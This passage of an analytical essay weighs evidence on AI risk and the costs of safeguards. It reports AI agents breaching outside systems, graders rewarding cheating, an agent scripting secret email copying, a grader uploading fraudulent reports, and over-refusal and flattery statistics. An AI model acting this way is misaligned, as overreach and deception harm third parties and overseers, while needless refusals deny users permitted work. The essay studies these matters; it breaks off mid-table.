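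When harms come in larger clusters, experience may give no warning. A disaster that harmed 12 million of the 1.2 billion users once every 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, would also average 12,000 cases a week. For most of that time, every user could truthfully say that nothing had gone wrong. Advocates who worry about catastrophe mostly have this kind of harm in mind, where a single cause hurts many people at once. A few years without such a disaster are therefore only weak evidence that none will happen, though the arithmetic gives no reason to expect one.

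### When nobody can check the theory

If experience can't settle how likely a disaster is, people have to rely on theory, and theory without feedback has a poor record. Prospect reports that some of the researchers who founded the field in the 1950s expected machines to think like humans within a couple of decades, and took skill at chess as a good sign of such thought. But the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 was built only to play chess. Evidence from use can correct experts much faster, as METR's first trial of working programmers did.

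Forecasts of extinction are far harder to correct. Ten quiet years wouldn't refute someone who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe in that time, because the forecast made quiet years more likely. A loose theory can also fit almost any result. If a model misbehaves in a test, that can be taken as evidence of danger, and if it behaves well, it may be hiding what it would do outside the test. Either explanation could be true in a particular case, but a theory that both results would confirm hasn't predicted anything. Confident forecasts that no catastrophe will happen have a similar weakness, because they also depend on a theory about systems nobody has built.

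In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that putting a number on speculation about existential risk makes it look like measurement. They point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. But they concede that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act, so they can't simply tell governments to wait for proof. They present the essay as the first step towards an approach that stays close to evidence while allowing for unknowns.

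In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) agrees that little empirical evidence supports experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe, and calls this shortage fortunate. He thinks that expert judgement may still be the best evidence available, but that officials don't need to ask for it as a probability. They could, for instance, ask which precautions would be worth taking whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%.

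Counting the deaths that AI has already caused wouldn't help much in estimating existential risk. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers doing this as analysts have for terrorist attacks. There are too few deaths to establish a trend, and any estimate would probably be very low. The estimate would also describe current AI, while the worry is about technology that may exist decades from now.

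The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo, rejects the idea that governments can give risks lower priority because they are "speculative". Its paper *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group has a point, because calling a risk speculative describes the evidence so far, and the evidence can change quickly. But many speculative risks stay speculative, so the label is still a reason to ask for more evidence before spending a lot on them.

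The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* turns the objection about failed predictions against Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, describing some of their claims about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". The claims described as "soon-to-be falsified" haven't failed yet. Narayanan and Kapoor also deserve some credit for making claims definite enough for events to prove wrong.

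Other critics question why people who build AI are treated as authorities on human extinction. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. Prospect complained that the press hardly examined the basis for such claims and assumed that the builders must know best. The linguist Emily Bender told the magazine that sceptical voices are ignored or treated as a separate category, and that "many different kinds of expertise" are needed. She is right that training models doesn't make anyone an expert on catastrophe. Whether an AI system could help kill billions of people depends on the system, but also on biology, computer security and how governments respond.

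This objection doesn't make users the authorities, since they generally know no more about pathogens than Hubinger does. Some people who distrust the builders' forecasts also don't want to leave the companies alone. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport calls for outside intervention because he thinks the companies' belief in superintelligence makes them incapable of reform.

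### Agents that reached outside organisations

Several incidents in 2026 gave both sides more concrete evidence to argue about. The best known is the attack on Hugging Face of 11 to 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, and had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. Drawing on that report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs,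 and that its agents had also got into other outside systems.

A breach in Australia took much longer to come to light. On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model researching public medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI learnt of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

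The damage seems to have been slight. Researchers use the portal for aggregate figures. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was angrier about the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to learn why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach.

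Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who had defended the subpoenas, flew to Sydney and apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

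Anthropic looked for similar cases after OpenAI's first disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of a real organisation, and three organisations were affected in all. In the worst case, the model reached several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It later disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of its Opus 4.6 model read a user's personal information on a third party's system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

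Anthropic's numbers fit the earlier arithmetic quite well. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and someone who checked 10,000 of them at random would have had about a 64% chance of missing all six. The six runs were not independent here either, because four of them hit the same organisation during the same exercise.

The people affected were third parties, and in most of these cases talking to them wouldn't have helped either, because they didn't know what had happened. Hugging Face noticed its intruder but couldn't tell whose it was. This counts against the idea that experience, even the victim's, will reveal what matters.

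Working closely with the models didn't guarantee knowing what they had done either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and most were discovered or disclosed months later. In one, a model took 24 years of hospital bed statistics from a government website without permission, and the AI system that graded its work marked some of the answers correct. Yoshua Bengio suspects that a similar fault lay behind the attack on Hugging Face, because a scoring program that doesn't detect cheating will reward it. A user who gives a high rating to a convincing wrong answer makes the same mistake, because feedback corrects only the errors that somebody notices.

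### How many cases there have been

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the attack on Hugging Face "one of 80 known incidents", as reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI itself had reported the 80 incidents as occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. It also notes that no court has ruled on the claims.

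METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times. The rise could mean that agents misbehave more often, that more people use them, or that more people report what they see.

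The totals can't match because each counts something different. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI admitting that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Of these sources, only Anthropic also said how many runs it had searched, so only its figures yield a rate, and that rate applies to its own cybersecurity tests.

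### From a breach to a catastrophe

The incidents do show that AI agents under test can get into the systems of real organisations without the developer noticing for weeks or months. Some people who advise deployers took this seriously at once. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told clients in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days didn't amount to an industry pattern but that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". The firm wrote this before the Australian case became public.

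The known harm fell far short of a catastrophe. It was mainly copied data, stolen credentials, some deleted records and a lot of work for investigators. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Kwon called the Australian breaches "not super sophisticated". Anthropic found that its models had used basic techniques and that none had pursued a goal of its own. Anthropic had also run the models without the safeguards it puts on released products, and says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

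Anthropic regards its cases as more an operational failure than a model failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access when they did. That interpretation favours the company, and it fits some cases better than others. It fits less well for Opus 4.7, which carried on in all four of its runs after recognising that the system it had entered was real. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging, though it admits three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

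The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls these "significant loss of control events" and notes that OpenAI's agents also took over much of the company's own computing. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI was arguably in that situation for a couple of days in July, since it didn't detect suspicious activity inside the company until the 19th.

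A catastrophe would take much more. The agents would have to keep running while people who knew about them tried to shut them down, and they would have to gain control of something that could hurt people on a very large scale. Hugging Face contained its intruder within days, and none of the other cases tested those later steps. Russell's claim that the same thing could easily happen in financial markets is a forecast.

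How much the incidents should change anyone's mind also depends on how likely they were under each rival theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees a 10% chance that present methods will lead to agents nobody can stop. If the events of 2026 were twice as likely under that theory as under its rivals, the odds go from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, and the 10% becomes about 18%. If the events were just as likely under the rivals, it stays at 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor already considered the world badly unprepared for cyberattacks, so a successful one by an AI agent doesn't refute them. Bonta, who dismisses stories of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies", blames a company culture that put growth before safety. The incidents are much harder to reconcile with the view that only theorists need to worry about agents going beyond their limits.

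Near misses may be the most useful evidence about rare disasters, because they happen more often and can show which safeguards failed. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so no user or third party could have reported anything. OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist manipulation but isn't sure.

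Finding cases like this requires searching a developer's records. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data using AI models. On 6 October, one of the AI graders the company uses in its tests tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings, so the work of the models doing the search needs checking too.

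## What safety measures cost the people who use AI

Few users will ever experience the kind of failure that OpenAI now searches its records for, but most will encounter safeguards, such as when a chatbot refuses to help them or a company withdraws a model they liked. Critics say safety advocates overlook these drawbacks, which users and deployers experience firsthand.

### Why safeguards block harmless requests

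Over-refusal is an AI system's refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. It results from the way developers build safeguards. They can train a model on examples of requests it should refuse and requests it should answer, and the model learns whatever distinguishes the two. If the word "kill" appears mostly in the requests to refuse, the model may decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Developers can also add a classifier, a separate program that scores each request for danger, and block every request that scores above a chosen threshold.

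Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier reads 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and gives each a score between 0 and 1:

| | Block above 0.9 | Block above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (true refusals) | 70 | 95 |
| Harmful requests answered | 30 | 5 |
| Harmless requests refused (false refusals) | 99 | 990 |
| Harmless requests answered | 9,801 | 8,910 |

Lowering the threshold stops 25 more harmful requests but also blocks 891 more harmless ones, about 36 for each harmful one. That is worth doing if a harmful answer does more than 36 times as much damage as a needless refusal. This is easy to believe when the answer would be instructions for making a pathogen, but not when it would be a rude poem.

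At the lower threshold, the classifier judges nine in ten harmless requests correctly, but harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that 91% of its refusals are mistakes. Most people who ran into this safeguard would be right to complain. A better classifier could both refuse fewer harmless requests and miss fewer harmful ones, so the trade-off is fixed only while the developer keeps the same classifier.

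Researchers have measured over-refusal for several years. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a test of 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The unsafe prompts matter because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. Several leading models refused many of the safe prompts, which the paper attributed to oversensitivity to particular words. Meta's Llama 2.0 dismissed a question about how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful".

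Because people can write only so many prompts by hand, *OR-Bench* (2024) used language models to produce about 80,000. The models wrote harmful prompts and turned them into harmless ones that still sounded harmful, and other models checked the results. The paper counts a refusal as a mistake whenever the model could have given a safe and plausible answer. One of its examples, borrowed from OpenAI, is a shop owner who asks about popular shoplifting methods to look out for. But a shoplifter could send the same words, so whether a request is harmless sometimes depends on who sends it, which the model usually can't check.

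### Low averages and a bad day for biologists

Developers publish over-refusal rates in system cards, the reports they release with new models, and the rates look tiny. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives a rate of 0.23% for Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The refusals came mainly on prompts about subjects such as chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. In July 2026 Anthropic claimed that Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

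*RefusalBench* (2026), which tested models on biological research prompts in May, gives a very different picture of one profession. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 81% of the whole set, which also included riskier prompts, while Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of it. The benign result comes from only 12 prompts, each sent five times, so it is less certain than 60 trials would suggest. The framing of the prompts also made a big difference for some models. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of them under the standard framing and 87% under another.

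The low and high figures come from different models and different prompts, but one product could easily produce both. A developer can truthfully report a tiny average while a virologist finds the same model nearly useless. Unnecessary refusals mainly affect people whose ordinary work sounds dangerous, and someone who looked only at averages would miss the problem. This is good evidence for the critics, but it doesn't show that Mistral's model is better, because a model that refuses almost nothing may also be helping people it shouldn't.

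The trade-off still appears in new models. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects. Each company chose its own test prompts, so these results can't be used to compare one company's models with the other's. They show that developers count false refusals and treat them as a fault, which is evidence against the idea that everyone who works on safety ignores them.

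### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

A refusal may delay someone by a few minutes, but a company can also withdraw the whole product. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes an unusually strong reaction from users, who organised under the hashtag #Keep4o and praised the older model's tone and consistency. Some had built their work around it, and others treated it as a romantic partner or their main source of comfort. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*.

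The next month OpenAI began routing sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models that spend longer working out an answer, even when a subscriber had chosen GPT-4o. Some subscribers complained that they were paying for one model and getting another, and that the company was treating adults like children. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, replied that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the model if a user asked. Routing works much like the classifier above, so it can affect a novelist writing a sad scene as well as a person in danger.

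On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called this a "calculated breach of trust", partly because of the short notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had started building their own versions.

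OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because hardly anyone still used it. *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026) gives the company's figure of 0.1% of users on any given day. That probably understates users' attachment to the model, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers but seems to have counted everyone. Even 0.1% of 100 million daily users would be 100,000 people. OpenAI's explanation makes the retirement an ordinary business decision, so it is a weaker example of a safety measure than the routing was. According to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (ypyl, 2026), OpenAI also said it would work on false refusals and offer adults a version of ChatGPT with looser filters, evidently in response to users who found ChatGPT too cautious.

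### The families who wanted stricter safeguards

Other users, and their families, thought OpenAI hadn't been cautious enough. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged him and that OpenAI rushed the model's release. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he broke the company's terms of use. Megan Garcia had sued Character.ai the year before, after the death of her 14-year-old son. She and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. In November, plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, four of them over deaths, claiming that GPT-4o was dangerously flattering.

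Lawsuits contain allegations, and a handful of them can't show how common a harm is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Like the 0.1% who still chose GPT-4o, this is a small share but a large number of people, about 1.2 million a week given OpenAI's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them.

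Evidence about flattery makes it harder to treat users' satisfaction as proof that a product is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people excessively. The company later said that it had given weight to users' thumbs-up ratings and that people who tried the new version had liked it. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update.

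Cheng and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more eager to use it again. These findings don't justify ignoring the #Keep4o users, some of whom relied on the model for ordinary work and knew what they were losing. But Krishnan's advice to listen to the people who use AI leaves open which users a developer should listen to. The Raines and Garcia also had more experience of the effects of chatbots than most investors or safety researchers.

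Newer models haven't solved the problem. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, reports very low over-refusal and some regressions in how the model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed these regressions in its own app by giving the model new standing instructions, but businesses that build products directly on the model don't get those instructions.

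### The Pentagon as a customer

The best-documented complaint by a customer comes from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms under which the department used Claude always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

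That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto over military operations. At a meeting on 24 February 2026 he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. Amodei answered that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance.

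On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He accused the company's leaders of being out of touch, calling them "people who have no idea what the real World is all about". In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a status that excludes a company from defence contracts. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Hegseth's under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

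Amodei had written in January that his proposals came from knowing how these models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. A developer probably knows better than the department whether its model can safely choose targets, but the department knows better what happens to an operation when a tool stops working halfway through. Neither kind of knowledge settles how much surveillance Americans should accept, and the people who might come under surveillance had no part in the negotiation.

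Over-refusal affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court in Washington nevertheless cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, evidently the CDC, as a reason to think the model might fail in an operation. Unlike these refusals, the limits on weapons and surveillance were terms in a contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor switch it off.

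Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The law in her case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage anything. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that this law covers risks from "any person" and that the majority decided it required no hostile intent. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's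 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In late November, the designation that the appeals court upheld was still in force, while Lin's injunction blocked the other.

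Michael repeated on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management, restrictions that go well beyond the two limits Lin describes. The same article says the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

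The dispute also seems to have been about more than the limits. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those terms work as OpenAI describes, the department is willing to accept limits much like Anthropic's. Amodei doubted that they do, and called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to staff that leaked in March.

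Organised business mostly took Anthropic's side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from TechNet, three other technology trade associations and a group that represents app makers. These groups may have cared more about a supplier's right to set its own terms than about autonomous weapons. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says the Trump-aligned institute filed the only outside brief for the government. The institute argued that a vendor's power to put conditions on critical technology is a risk even without bad intent. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that the institute cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models when it later opposed a rehearing.

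### What deployers pay

This dispute also created expenses for companies that had merely bought Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns of legal risk and disruption for federal contractors that rely on Anthropic's models. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to trace even indirect uses of the technology, which could mean checking every piece of software that a supplier built with Claude. Mondaq adds that contractors have to remove the technology only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Anthropic's limits started the dispute, but the department could have bought from another company without barring its contractors from using Claude, so it is responsible for much of this expense.

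Safety measures more directly hinder companies that want to use AI to defend their computer systems. A model that finds security flaws can help a company repair them or help a criminal exploit them. Anthropic first released its Mythos model in April 2026 through a programme for defensive security work, and defenders outside the programme had to wait. With Fable 5.1, in September, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and admitted that its classifiers would still block some benign security work. It says they make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than Opus 5's. A small firm that wants to test its own website may find Opus 5 more useful, even though it is less capable. Attackers can meanwhile look for a model with weaker safeguards.

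The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and then passed the request to an Opus model. The figure seems to include requests that Anthropic meant to block, so the share of mistakes should be lower. The headline misleadingly suggests that the model blocked "Hello" in nearly one session in twenty.

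The effect of delay on users is harder to measure. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January 2027 instead of November so it could first improve security and alignment. Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and could grow, and that no particular incident prompted it. Customers who can't wait may switch to a competitor, so Anthropic bears much of the loss itself. If a law delayed every developer, those customers would have no such alternative. Amodei has proposed one such rule, a 14-day wait before a developer uses a new frontier model to build its successor. Users would barely notice two weeks, though he expects the period might lengthen as models improve.

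The expense of complying with safety laws is separate from the burden on users, and it depends heavily on whether a law exempts small firms. Scott Alexander's estimate of 1–2% of training costs covers only the compliance expense. An advocate who counted nothing else would deserve the charge of overlooking the burden on users.

### Whether customers pay for safety

Advocates can reply that customers are also buying reliability and security. Most of the firms McKinsey surveyed named security and risk as the main barrier to using AI agents, though it is less clear whether customers choose products on that basis.

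Anthropic's commercial success is evidence that a company can refuse its government's demands, sell models that turn biologists away, and still prosper. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), although it says the Pentagon's exclusion has cost it billions in lost business. But Anthropic's customers may have bought Claude because it writes good code. Hegseth praised the model's capabilities while trying to remove its limits, and plenty of businesses may feel the same. A fair test would need two equally capable models at the same price, one with stronger safeguards than the other, and no such pair has been on the market.

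Whether customers want a safeguard probably depends on whom it protects. A bank will pay for an agent that doesn't delete its files or leak its customers' data, because the bank would suffer the loss. It gains almost nothing when the same model refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, and it loses a little whenever that safeguard wrongly blocks its own staff. Flattery is even harder for the market to correct, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the model that was worse for them. Developers therefore have a much stronger commercial reason to build safeguards their customers want for themselves than safeguards that mainly protect third parties.

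## Who can claim to represent people affected by AI

Third parties can't avoid an AI system by switching products, so their protection often depends on others speaking for them. Many people offer to do this. Sacks has spoken for start-ups, Anthropic for its business customers, and safety advocates for humanity as a whole.

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave the standard account of what makes someone a representative. One meaning of representation is authorisation, in which people give someone the right to act for them, usually by election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* pairs this with accountability, the power to punish or remove that person later. Another meaning is resemblance, as when a parliament has the same share of women or farmers as the country. Pitkin preferred to see representation as "acting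 in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

A person can represent a group by being chosen by its members, resembling them or serving their interests, and can do any one of these without the others. Warehouse workers might elect a legislator who has never worked in a warehouse and who ignores them once in office. A fellow worker they didn't choose resembles them but may want something different. A lawyer who wins them compensation has served their interests, even if she has little in common with them and they never voted for her.

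In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) objects that Pitkin treats the interests of the represented as already known. In his view, anyone who claims to represent a group also portrays it, and may portray it wrongly. He divides a representative claim into five parts. A *maker* presents a *subject* (often himself) to an *audience* as standing for an *object*, which is a portrayal of some real people or things (the *referent*).

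In October 2025, for example, Sacks presented the administration as defending start-ups against state laws, while Clark, in reply, portrayed them as willing to accept simple rules that exempted small firms. No start-up confirmed either man's account in the exchange.

Saward thinks unelected people can also claim to represent others, and mentions the musician Bob Geldof. Such a claim depends on how people respond, since they can always ask "who are you to tell me what I want?" Saward's later paper, *Making Representations*, argues that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. That helps only if people have heard the claim and can refuse it. A start-up founder can contradict Sacks online, but a job applicant whose CV was rejected by a program may not know that anyone is speaking for her, or even that a program was involved.

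### Who counts as affected

Another approach is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it was very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find. Dahl also saw that the principle had strange results. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the outcome mattered so much to them. People in Kenya or the Philippines could now make the same argument about American decisions on frontier models.

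The philosopher Robert Goodin found a deeper difficulty with giving a say to everyone a decision affects. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) illustrates it with a choice between two options, one that would change only A's situation and one that would change only B's. If only the person whose situation changes deserves a say, nobody knows whether to invite A or B until the decision has been made. It seems better to invite both, since both had something at stake. But then everyone whom any of the options might affect deserves a say, and that includes almost everybody, because money or time spent on one thing could always have gone to another. Goodin accepted this and concluded that, ideally, nearly everyone alive could vote on nearly every decision, wherever it was made.

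Suppose a developer must choose between releasing a model now and spending six more months on its safeguards. Some third parties may suffer from misuse if it releases the model, and some patients may miss a treatment that the model would have helped to find if it waits. Anyone who counts only the victims of release, or only the customers who would have to wait, has already decided the answer by choosing whom to consult. Goodin's reasoning implies that both groups deserve a say.

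Goodin knew that a worldwide vote on everything was impractical and suggested looking for the nearest workable arrangement. Lagerspetz replies that people had hoped to use the principle to decide who should have a say in a decision. Goodin's version excludes no one, so they need another principle to set limits.

Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would give a say only to people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. This is more manageable, but it does little to settle who should have a say over AI, because people disagree about which consequences are foreseeable. If human extinction is one of them, everyone alive has a claim to a say in how frontier models are developed. Otherwise, only users, workers, people who live near data centres, and others with more ordinary interests do.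 We would therefore have to judge whether extinction is foreseeable before we knew who should help make that judgment.

Including too many people can also be unfair. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that matters to a thousand people but on which a million others may also vote. Goodin expected the million to vote more or less at random and cancel out, but Lagerspetz points out that people also vote on prejudice and trivial interests. The users who wanted GPT-4o back could easily lose a vote among all ChatGPT users, most of whom lost nothing when it was removed and some of whom probably thought attachment to the model was silly.

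In his newer essay *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin argues that states let neighbours vote together because neighbours used to have the most frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings with each other. Where that is no longer true, he thinks the people who do have such dealings should vote together instead. A woman in Lagos who confides in a chatbot every night may depend more on its developer's decisions than someone who lives across the street from the developer's office does. But Goodin says his principle covers only who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote, so it doesn't follow that a company should hold a referendum before releasing a model.

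Fung and Gray also describe weaker uses of the principle. People can have influence without a vote, for instance by speaking at a public meeting, joining a union, or living under a law that requires decision-makers to review the effects on them. The principle can also help identify decisions worth investigating. If a decision damages someone's important interests and that person has no way to influence it, something may be wrong. The rejected job applicant's case would merit investigation on these grounds, regardless of anyone's views on superintelligence.

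### How the claimants compare

The organisations that speak about AI answer to very different people:

| Claimant | Who can choose or remove its leaders | Affected people with no part in that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | Voters | Foreigners, children |
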